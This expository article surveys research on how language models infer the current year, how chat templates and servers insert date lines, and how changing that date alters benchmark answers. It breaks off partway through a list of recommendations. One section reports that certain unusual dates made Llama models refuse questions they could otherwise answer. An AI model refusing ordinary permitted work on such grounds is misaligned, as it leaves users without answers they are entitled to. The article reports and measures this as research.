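Qwen3.5-27B had the best associative result, with 187 exact matches, far more than chance would explain. A stated year can therefore affect a model's grammar. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both tests. In Gemma 3 4B, the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did. So the claim that prompts move only the declarative year holds for only some models. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

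A model could give a user the right date and then write about recent events as if they hadn't happened yet. For example, a model with an associative year of 2026 might correctly give the year as 2028 and then write that a 2027 election "will" decide something. But the test covers only the opening words of a sentence, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a full answer.

### Other evidence of time inside models

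Earlier work had found dates in activations, though not the current date. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 37,500 historical figures through Meta's Llama 2 models. They fitted a linear probe to predict each figure's year of death from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They did the same for the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

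On held-out names and titles, the probes for the largest model explained 84%, 89% and 75% of the variation in dates. Non-linear probes did hardly any better, so the activations contain the dates in a simple form.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also build a date out of simpler features, such as whether someone was a Roman emperor. To test whether the model does use date information, they fixed the value of a single neuron, one of the model's basic computing units, while the model completed sentences about a famous song, film and book that ended "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade that the model predicted. This is causal evidence, but only for one neuron and three well-known works, and it doesn't show what year the model assumes it is now.

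Facts that depend on a stated year also seem to rely on particular components. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". They searched for attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, that mattered for these prompts but not for timeless facts such as the color of a fruit. They found one or two in each of three models and switched them off:

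| Model | Facts tied to a year | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

*Average probability of the correct answer, before and after.*

The same heads were active, though less strongly, when the prompt contained "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "2004". In one example, the model wrongly named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president, and adding a head's output from other prompts changed the answer to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev.

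The effect is specific to time but modest. Llama 2 kept more than four-fifths of its performance without the two heads, so it must also connect facts to years elsewhere. Every prompt named or described a year. The heads may help a model recall who was president in 2004, but something else has to supply the year if the prompt leaves it out.

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) pushed models toward other periods. They averaged a model's activations while it wrote as if in a past era, subtracted the average for modern writing, and added the difference to the activations during new prompts. When asked how to live a good life, Qwen2.5-14B then answered in Old English or in sentences with "thou shalt". With the researchers' simplest method, 34% of the people, objects and ideas in the model's answers came from after the target era, compared with 26% for a version that fits a smooth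 curve through the eras.

So activations contain a signal that shifts both the style and the content of an answer toward a period. An and colleagues could not fully separate style from content. When they removed the part of the signal associated with old-fashioned style, answers for the oldest era included more material from later periods. Their eras also span centuries, with the modern one beginning in 1700 for English, so the method can't distinguish 2023 from 2026.

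Another study, *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), looked for a reference point near the present by asking 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to rate distant years as more alike, much as people find distant things harder to tell apart. The years a model distinguished most sharply should therefore lie near its own present. The sharpest distinctions were around 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data extends to 2023. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and they set the reference point to 2025 for their main analysis. The ratings support the idea of a rough "now" in some models, but verb tense locates it much better.

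### Telling a model that its knowledge ends earlier

A prompt can also tell a model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date. Researchers want models to do this so they can test forecasting on past events and check the answers immediately. For example, they could ask a model to ignore everything after 2018 and predict events of 2020. If the model can't ignore the later information, it may seem to forecast well only because its training data included the results.

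Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this with instructions such as "your memory ends on December 31" of a given year. They used three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States, with a cutoff before the change.
- 303 questions about words with new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock and not an app.
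- 689 questions that a later event affects without being mentioned. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the instruction worked for 82.5% of the changed facts and 70.0% of the words, but for only 19.2% of the indirect questions. The models could withhold a later fact when asked for it directly, but later events still shaped their answers to indirect questions.

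Gao and colleagues scored the answers leniently. For facts and indirect questions, they counted any change of answer as a success. For words, the model's new definition only had to be closer to the old meaning than its usual definition was. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o.

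These figures may not be stable. In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same instruction and the indirect questions, and its answer changed in 56.7% of cases. They had kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may account for part of the difference. They also used a stricter score, which counted a changed answer only if it was correct for the earlier date. This lowered Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 51.4% to 39.0%, so about a quarter of its changed answers were still wrong.

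Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o's strict score on the indirect questions rises from 50.5% to 64.6% if the model first restates its cutoff in a short sentence. Telling it to think step by step lowers the score to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that this kind of reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff, which then influence the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 succeed even though they also reason. They learned to do so during training, which may produce quite different reasoning from the one-line instruction given to GPT-4o. The step-by-step instruction made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b, which also learned to reason in training.

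Even direct questions about whether an event has happened remain difficult. In another test, Asai and colleagues took 900 events from the 13th century onward that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model to assume a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event, then asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The right answer was always no. With the plain instruction, the model answered 67.3% correctly when the cutoff was the year of the event, and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. The question itself makes the task harder, since naming an event suggests that it happened. When the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled a relevant fact from before it, average accuracy rose to 89.5%.

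## How the current date gets into the prompt

Researchers wrote the date line themselves in the experiments on stated years, but in ordinary use software writes it. The date can come from the model's chat template, the provider's server, an app's system prompt or a tool that the model calls during the session. Some requests contain no date.

### Chat templates

Meta's *Llama 3.1* gives the full text that a Llama 3.1 or 3.2 model receives when a user asks for the capital of France. After a marker that opens the system message come two lines:

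```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 23 July 2024
```

The prompt then continues with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", a marker that ends the system message, and the question, which is the only part the user typed.

The cutoff line is fixed text, but the date line is generated by code. In *chat template.jinja*, the template of a model that someone fine-tuned from Llama 3.2, the code joins the words "Today Date: " to a variable named date_string. Llama 3.2's template sets this variable to the date passed by the software that calls it, if there is one. Otherwise, it calls a function that reads the clock of the computer preparing the request, or uses July 26, 2024 if the software is too old to have that function.

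Llama 3.1's template gives July 26, 2024, as the current date unless the software passes another one, according to Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date automatically, but that is true only where a service passes the date. If a company runs the model on its own machines and doesn't pass the date, the prompt will contain a date more than two years old.

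Zahran and colleagues inspected the templates of six open models:

| Model | Cutoff line | Form of the date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | 05 Dec 2026 | Clock |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 05 Dec 2026 | Fixed, unless the software passes a date |
| SmolLM3 3B | June 2025 | 05 December 2026 | Clock |
| Granite 3.3 8B | April 2024 | December 05, 2026 | Clock, if the developer writes no system message |
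| Mistral Small 24B | 2023-10-01 | 2026-12-05 | Clock, if the developer writes no system message |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2024-06 | 2026-12-05 | Clock |

*The third column shows December 5, 2026, in each template's format.*

Granite and Mistral put the date in a default system message, which is replaced when a developer supplies their own. A developer who adds "You are a patient math tutor" therefore removes the date, probably without noticing. The Llama templates keep the date line and put the developer's message below it.

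The same model can also get its date in different ways. The gpt-oss template takes the date from the clock. With harmony, OpenAI's library for preparing the model's prompts, the developer's code supplies the date through a setting named "conversation start date".

### Dates added on the server

Developers often use a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the provider's servers. The provider assembles the final prompt, so developers can't inspect it.

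*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a test from August 15, 2025, in which GPT-5 received only the words "current date" and returned that day's date. When a system prompt told it to speak French, it returned the same date in French. OpenAI evidently adds a hidden prompt containing the date, which the developer's system prompt does not replace.

A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduces the hidden message from the same day. It contains a knowledge cutoff of October 2024, the current date, and a request to avoid heavy formatting because the output may go to a program. The date is more certain than the exact wording. A model asked to repeat hidden text may paraphrase or invent some of it, but it would be unlikely to name the right day by chance if it hadn't been given the date.

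The same reasoning applies to later tests of GPT-5.1 and Qwen3, which both gave the correct date when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the system prompt empty. The researchers called Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. Qwen3's own template contains no date, and the researchers had turned off tools and internet access, so a server must have added the date. A model's published template is therefore not enough to tell whether a hosted copy receives a date.

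Developers have few ways to override a date that a server adds. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent had to behave as if the date were always February 6. When instructed to do so, GPT-5.2 complied, but gpt-5-mini gave the injected date, February 12. In the discussion under *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, OpenAI first said it would seriously consider a setting to override the date, but later said the setting would not come soon.

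### Anthropic's published date lines

Anthropic's apps include the date in the system prompt. The company publishes one core prompt for each current model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off and doesn't publish the other versions. The prompts don't apply to API requests.

The published text contains a placeholder, which the app replaces with the date. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of captured prompts, shows one result: "The current date is Friday, April 17, 2026." Including the weekday means the model doesn't have to calculate it, which models can get wrong. In a Google forum thread, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a user reports asking several Gemini models for the weekdays of a list of dates and getting many wrong answers.

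Anthropic has paired the date with instructions since at least July 2024. In the prompt in its *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), the model's knowledge is described as last updated in August 2023. The instructions are to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

The November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps this comparison, now using May 2026, and adds more detailed guidance. If an event may have happened after the cutoff, the model should say that it often can't know either way. When asked who holds an office, it should give the latest name it has, warn that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff that the model can't look up, the model should neither confirm nor deny that it happened. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains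 the same guidance with a June 2026 cutoff.

The current date doesn't give a model any information about what happened after its training cutoff, so Anthropic also writes a few facts about later events into the prompt by hand. According to the Opus 5 prompt, the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. Willison noted that the Opus 4.6 prompt named the US president.

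### Requests without a date, and why providers add one

In June 2025, *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025) reported tests of direct API requests to Google's Gemini models, including one for a calendar entry for lunch "the day after tomorrow". It concluded that developers had to include the current time themselves.

A thread from April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes a failure in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. A user was debugging a script whose output contained dates in 2025. The model described these dates as far in the future and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user gave the date as April 3, 2025, the model replied that its "internal system clock" showed April 3, 2024. The model has no such clock, and it probably took the day and month from the user's message and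 the year from its training.

Such an error can waste a programmer's time even when the task doesn't involve dates. One user in the thread describes searching for a nonexistent clock fault because the model kept attributing an unrelated problem to the date. *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* describes similar trouble in January 2026, when the model treated a log file dated 2026 as a bug.

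Other users found that Gemini's consumer app gave the correct date. They attributed this to its tools, which AI Studio leaves off by default. A tool such as web search provides the current date when the model calls it. But a model that already treats 2024 as the current year may not call the tool, whereas a date line is in the prompt from the start.

Models usually answer questions about relative time correctly when the prompt states the date. A reply in *Time craziness from the past* gives the example of a 20-day experiment that began on April 1, 2025. On April 15, six days remain, but a model that assumes it is 2024 would conclude that the experiment hasn't started. According to the reply, Gemini 2.5 handled such a question properly once the system instruction included the date, although another user reported that the model ignored the date.

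In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI employee explained why the company had added similar text to developers' prompts for GPT-4o mini. The text apparently gave the model's knowledge cutoff rather than the current date, and OpenAI added it because the model then did better on recent events. The employee wrote that the alternative was to document the extra prompting and hope every developer read about it, but "we wanted things to just work". The employee also conceded that OpenAI should have documented the change.

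This default is reasonable for someone who builds a calendar assistant and never thinks about dates, but it is a problem for a developer who needs the prompt to stay the same every day. That developer may not discover the date line until something breaks.

### How the date line can be wrong

**Fixed dates.** The July 2024 fallback can reach a model even when its template is designed to read the clock. In the published logs of a well-known leaderboard, Zahran and colleagues found Llama 3.2 prompts dated July 26, 2024, from a run on September 27. People also write fixed dates into their instructions. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes having a model review a set of standing instructions. The model found a date that was giving every session the wrong day.

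**Wrong clocks.** A template that reads the computer's clock inserts the clock's date even when it is wrong. Many systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so a machine that loses its clock setting may show January 1, 1970. Another common reset value is January 1, 2000. Both dates are decades before the cutoff in any model's template, so the prompt would give a current date earlier than the model's cutoff.

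**Time zones.** Servers often keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and nine hours behind Tokyo. If the prompt uses the UTC date, a New Yorker who asks about "tomorrow" at 8 p.m. on December 5 gets an answer for December 7, because the date in the prompt is already December 6. In winter, the date is a day ahead in New York from 7 p.m. to midnight. In Tokyo, it is a day behind from midnight to 9 a.m. all year. None of the formats in the table above includes a time or a time zone, so the model can't detect the difference.

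Providers save computation by caching, which means storing the model's work on the beginning of a prompt and reusing it for later requests that begin with the same tokens. Reuse stops at the first token that differs. The Llama layout puts the date near the top, so when the date changes, almost none of the stored work can be reused.

Including the date in a prompt costs little because it changes only once a day, but a clock time changes with every request. *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API* describes a date line that was extended from "Thu, 8 Jan 2026" to include the time down to the second, after which caching stopped working. Replacing the time with "Evening" fixed the problem. Developers therefore have a financial reason to keep the line vague.

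This kind of cache requires an exact match, so it can't supply yesterday's date by itself. Yesterday's date can still reach the model if an application stores the finished prompt and sends it again the next day.

**Long sessions.** A date supplied at the start of a conversation can become outdated before the conversation ends. Harmony calls its setting "conversation start date", and an earlier version of Anthropic's page says the apps provide the date at the start of every conversation. Suppose a user opens a chat on December 30, 2026, and returns to it on January 2, 2027, to ask which tax-free threshold applies today. In the earlier example of a law passed before the cutoff, the threshold rises from 12,000 to 14,000 on January 1. If the date line still gives December 30, the model would reasonably answer 12,000. The same can happen to an agent that works on one task for days.

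Updating the line creates a different problem, because the new date then appears above old messages. A template that reads the clock reformats the whole conversation for each request, so the date changes after midnight, while the earlier messages usually have no dates of their own. If the user wrote "I have to file this tomorrow" on December 30 and continues the conversation on January 2, the model reads that sentence under the new date and may take the deadline to be January 3. Software can avoid this by leaving the original date in place and attaching the new date to the latest message.

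A system prompt can give the right date but a wrong or outdated knowledge cutoff. According to *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, OpenAI's system prompt for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, gave a cutoff of June 2024. The model cited this line as the reason it could not reliably state later facts. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, so the false cutoff kept the model from using knowledge it had.

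A conversation can also contain more than one cutoff. Anthropic warns in its Opus 5 prompt that users can switch models partway through, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may have been correct for the model that wrote it.

### An input that nobody in the conversation chose

The user chooses the question and the developer chooses the instructions and documents, but the date line usually comes from infrastructure that reads a clock. Zahran and colleagues point out that this line changes every day without any action by the user or developer, and that software rarely records it with the model's output. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same version of a model on different days without knowing that it received different prompts.

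The line is also nearly identical across a service, because on a given day only time zones make it differ between sessions that use the same template. At the end of December 31, 2026, a line in gpt-oss's format changes from 2026-12-31 to 2027-01-01, so the year, month and day all change at once in every new prompt.

Other automatically added details, such as the user's location, could have similar effects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no evidence that any of the models or services they examined add the user's location. Locations also vary from user to user, so a model's response to them would not shift every session in the same direction on the same day.

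## What changes when only the date changes

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how changing the date in the prompt affects answers that shouldn't depend on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recorded how much models' test scores change, and Zahran and colleagues recorded which individual answers change. Between two ordinary dates, a score typically changes by about two points, but about three times as many answers switch between right and wrong as that difference suggests.

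### The best and worst dates of a year

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine open models on six data sets for every date of 2024. Five of the data sets have right and wrong answers:

| Test | Content | Questions in the full test | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 14,042 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 198 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
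| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1,172 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 1,319 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

*Gaps are percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. The average is over the nine models.*

Changing the date also changed scores on the sixth data set, a translation test. Larger models were no less sensitive to the date. The largest of the nine, gpt-oss-120b, had the widest gap on four of the five tests in the table.

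The researchers probably used only some of the questions in the larger tests. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, and seven of the nine MMLU gaps are whole multiples of 1/285. That pattern would be very unlikely with the full sets, but it fits samples of 132 and 285 questions. If the MMLU sample had 285 questions, its largest gap of 3.5 points amounts to ten questions.

A best-to-worst gap also overstates the difference between two ordinary dates, because it uses only the most extreme results of the year. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins every day for a year. Two days typically differ by five or six heads, but the highest and lowest days differ by almost 30, although the coins are the same every day. If the scores on different dates were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected differences would be

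$$E\,|\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2| \approx 1.1\,\sigma \qquad\qquad E\,[\text{best} - \text{worst of 366}] \approx 5.9\,\sigma$$

Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67% on MMLU, with a standard deviation across dates of 0.5 points (0.78% of the score). Two random dates would therefore differ by about 0.6 points, or one or two of the 285 questions. The best and worst dates differed by 2.1 points, or six questions.

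Another problem with the gaps in math, code and translation is that changing the date acts partly like changing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. For these tasks, the models sampled tokens at random with a fixed seed, so a given date always produces the same output. But a new date can shift the probabilities enough for the model to draw a different token, and from then on the random choices apply to a different text.

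Suppose a model always gets the same result on 120 of 132 math problems and solves each of the other 12 half the time. Its best and worst scores in 366 runs would differ by about seven points, even if the date had no effect. The average gap on GSM8K was 7.8 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between seeds on a single date, so ordinary sampling could explain much of the gap.

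They also expected step-by-step reasoning to make the date matter less, but Llama 3.1 8B's scores on MMLU varied more when the model reasoned before answering. They attribute this to the date changing an early token, which the rest of the reasoning then builds on. The same doubt applies here, since part of the increase may instead come from sampling, which they used for the reasoning but not for the direct answers. Still, small changes probably do grow during long reasoning. Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and found the most changed answers in SmolLM3 and gpt-oss-20B, the two models that reason at length.

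Putting five solved examples in the prompt barely reduced the average gap on the multiple-choice tests, from 2.5 points to 2.3.

### No date is good for every model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little evidence that some dates are generally better for evaluators to use. They checked whether a date that raised a model's score above its yearly average on one multiple-choice test also did so on another, and whether it did so for other models. The two scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, close to the 50% expected by chance.

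Some models' scores on individual tests drifted over the year. The correlation between date and score, calculated for each model on each test, had a median of 0.02 but ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and independent daily results would almost never produce correlations as large as those extremes. Zahran and colleagues found a possible reason for the drift. In the two Llama models, the month accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly a date changed the output, so neighboring dates tended to have similar effects. In Mistral Small, the year mattered most.

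Even small differences in score can change a ranking. With the date set to June 26, 2024, Qwen3-Next 80B came first on MMLU and gpt-oss-120b second. With June 27, they changed places. Without any date, gpt-oss-120b scored 83.3% and Qwen3-Next 80B scored 82.6%, a difference of two questions if the sample had 285. A gap that small is weak evidence about which model knows more, whatever the date.

### How answers flip while the score stays still

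An average score can hide most of what changes. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions with two different dates in the prompt:

| | Right on March 3 | Wrong on March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on March 2** | 66 | 4 |
| **Wrong on March 2** | 3 | 27 |

*Invented numbers.*

The model gets 70 questions right on March 2 and 69 on March 3, so its score falls by one point. But seven questions switched between right and wrong. Churn is the share of questions that switch, in this case 7%. If $a$ questions go from right to wrong and $b$ from wrong to right, out of $N$, then

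$$\text{churn} = \frac{a+b}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{score change} = \frac{b-a}{N}$$

Zahran and colleagues measured churn in six models on four tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use no commas". They used 96 questions for each of the 24 combinations of model and test. They chose nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and compared all 36 pairs of dates. They call these dates plausible because someone could have tested the models on them.

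The median churn was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in score was only 2.3 points. This is about what we should expect if each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, since seven such flips leave a net change of about two questions on average. Moving the date by one day gave a median churn of 4.3%.

Some of the flips involve differences in reasoning. One question asks for which values $x^2+1$ equals zero in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. When the date was February 10, 2025, Llama 3.2 3B calculated $1^2+1=2$, decided this was not zero and answered that there were no solutions. When the date was February 12, it correctly answered $x=1$.

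Churn still misses changes that don't affect whether an answer is correct. The text of the final answer differed in 38% to 81% of comparisons between two plausible dates, depending on the model. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of differing answers to the IFEval prompts without showing it which date produced which answer. It rated one answer above the other in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the tested model. Many of the differences therefore affected more than a word or two.

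For some pairs of dates, scores differed much more than average. On IFEval, gpt-oss-20B scored 49.0% with one plausible date and 72.9% with another. The researchers had picked some of the dates for their strong effect on the output, so scores for two random dates would rarely differ this much.

### Close decisions

The date mostly affects questions on which a model is unsure. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions it answered the same way on every date, and 42% on the others. With four options, 42% can be a narrow lead, so a small shift in the probabilities can put another option first. This also explains the small gaps on ARC-Challenge, where the models were more often right and better calibrated.

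High confidence doesn't guarantee a stable answer, however. Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% to answers that changed with the date.

Scoring methods may exaggerate the date's effect. *Flaw or Artifact* (2025) examined seven models' sensitivity to rewording and found that much of it came from scoring methods that compare token probabilities or require exact wording. Scores varied much less when a language model judged whether the answers were right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used token probabilities for their multiple-choice tests, so this criticism applies to the gaps they found there. But scoring can't explain the whole effect, because HumanEval scores also changed with the date, and HumanEval tests the model's code by running it.

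### A week of GPT-5.1

All these results come from open models, whose prompts researchers can control completely. To see whether commercial models react too, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the three multiple-choice tests on GPT-5.1 from December 3 to 9, 2025. OpenAI's servers added the date, so they had to wait for each new day. The scores varied by up to 4% on GPQA, or about eight questions.

They ran each test twice on each date, and the two scores always agreed. Random variation between requests therefore probably doesn't explain the change, but something else that differed between days could have caused it. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. About 20% of the variation in its average score followed daily and weekly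 rhythms. A date line that changes once a day can't cause differences between morning and evening, so the researchers suspect that the service itself changes with demand.

Providers also change models after release. *GardenBench* (2026) describes daily tests of hosted models in July 2026, in which scores rose and fell from day to day. OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had altered one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, since launch. A deliberate update is less likely to have affected the GPT-5.1 test, which used a dated version of the model. But one week of results can't separate the effect of the date line from the effect of the day the test ran.

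### Searching for harmful dates

Ordinary dates are a mild test, so Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million date strings for the most damaging ones. The strings covered years from 0000 to 9999 and included impossible dates such as February 31. For each model and test, they used an algorithm to search for dates that changed the output as much as possible on one set of questions. They then measured the loss of accuracy on 96 other questions.

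Only the two Llama models had losses too large to put down to chance:

| Model | Test | Date in the prompt | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | January 17, 3846 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | May 1, 1342 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | September 28, 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | February 25, 1941 | 18.8 |

The models lost points mostly by refusing to answer, and some refusals included doubts about the date. With the year set to 3846, Llama 3.1 8B got 36 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and at least 33 of those answers contained refusal language. The knowledge was largely still there, as a second way of scoring showed. With the 1941 date, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell 18.8 points when it wrote a reply, but only 5.2 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead.

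The cutoff line in the Llama template contributes to the problem, because a date in 1941 contradicts a cutoff of December 2023. When the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, Llama 3.2 3B no longer lost points on MMLU with the 1941 date. But a strange year is not enough by itself to lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B lost none with July 14 in 1342 or 3846, although it lost a lot with the two dates in the table. The other four templates also state a cutoff, and none of those models lost accuracy through refusals.

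These results matter little for a computer with a correct clock, or even for one with a usual clock failure, since January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000 had about the same effect as random plausible dates. No plausible date lowered any model's score by a statistically significant amount compared with its baseline date. The largest drop was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, mainly because the model more often failed to finish its answer. But with only 96 questions per test, the study could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

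The results of some safety tests also depended on the date in the prompt.

### Does the date matter more than batch size?

Even with identical prompts, greedy decoding doesn't always produce identical text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the grouping affects the order of these additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the small difference can change which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

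Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date has a larger effect than batch size. The standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score was 0.78% of its average across dates and 0.61% across eight batch sizes. Rewording the system prompt also gave 0.78%, so the date had about the same effect as other small edits to the prompt.

Zahran and colleagues found no detectable difference between moving the date by one day and changing the batch size from 32 to 8:

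| Model | Different batch size | One day later | Two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.5% |

*Average churn over the four tests.*

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One compares the effect of batch size with that of dates from a whole year, and the other compares it with that of consecutive days. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both comparisons, dates further apart had about 1.3 times the effect of batch size in each study. For the four models outside the Llama family, the results for dates and batch size are so close that neither has a clearly larger effect.

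The difference between 0.78% and 0.61% is also uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from only eight values is typically off by about a quarter, roughly the size of this difference. Numerical effects can also be much larger in other settings, so there is no general answer to which matters more. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the type of graphics processor and the number of processors, and found a standard deviation of 9 points for a small reasoning model on a math competition test. This variation almost disappeared when they calculated with more digits.

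Zahran and colleagues single out the date because researchers don't normally fix it for a test, as they do batch size. That is a good reason for researchers to record the date when they run a model on their own machines. On a hosted service, the evaluator controls neither the date nor the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that a server may combine requests from different users, so the batch size can vary from one request to the next.

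### What this means for sampled answers

Most people don't use greedy decoding. Chatbots usually sample their tokens at random, which makes the date's effect on any one conversation harder to see. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with a probability of 51% on one date and 49% on the next:

| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Always right | Always wrong |
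| 100 sampled sessions | About 51 right | About 49 right |

*Invented numbers, with one wrong alternative.*

Under greedy decoding, a shift of two points reverses the answer. With sampling, two people who ask this question on the same day already get different answers about half the time, and the new date barely raises that rate. A churn of 6.6% is therefore the share of questions that were close enough to a tie for the date to change the answer, not the share of users who get a different answer because the date changed.

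A small shift can still matter to a provider. Over a million sessions with this question, a two-percentage-point rise in the error rate adds 20,000 wrong answers, though no single user could notice the difference. When the date changes the probabilities a lot, sampling doesn't keep users from seeing the effect. If a strange date raises the chance of a refusal from 1% to 60%, most users will get a refusal.

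Neither study measured how the date changes these probabilities when answers are sampled. Researchers would have to ask each question many times for each date and compare how often the model answers correctly. Detecting a shift from 51% to 49% on a single question would take about 5,000 answers per date, or 50 per date on each of 100 questions with the same shift.

Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated answers reduce the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about four points, which is more than the two points by which scores typically moved between dates. When the aim is to estimate a model's general ability, the choice of questions can matter more than the date.

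Repeated sampling is also becoming the only option for some models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return token probabilities, so evaluators cannot request greedy decoding or see which other answers were nearly as likely.

### Pinning the date

Evaluators can solve this by setting the date to a fixed value, so that every run uses the same prompt. When Zahran and colleagues kept the date and all other settings the same, their models reproduced every answer exactly.

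Few evaluators seem to pin and record the template's date. Zahran and colleagues examined the code of eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards, including EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and OpenAI's simple-evals. None pinned the date by default, and none recorded it separately in its results. Four could save the full prompt, mostly in optional logs, and a researcher could recover the date from it.

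The researchers also found 16 conference papers whose experiments used a model with a template that inserts the current date. None stated the date in the prompt, although thirteen named the type of graphics processor and ten gave the temperature or mentioned greedy decoding. For three of the papers, the released code contains a fixed date that the paper doesn't mention.

Zahran and colleagues recommend three steps:

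- **Pin the date**, through the template's date setting if it has one, or by editing the template.
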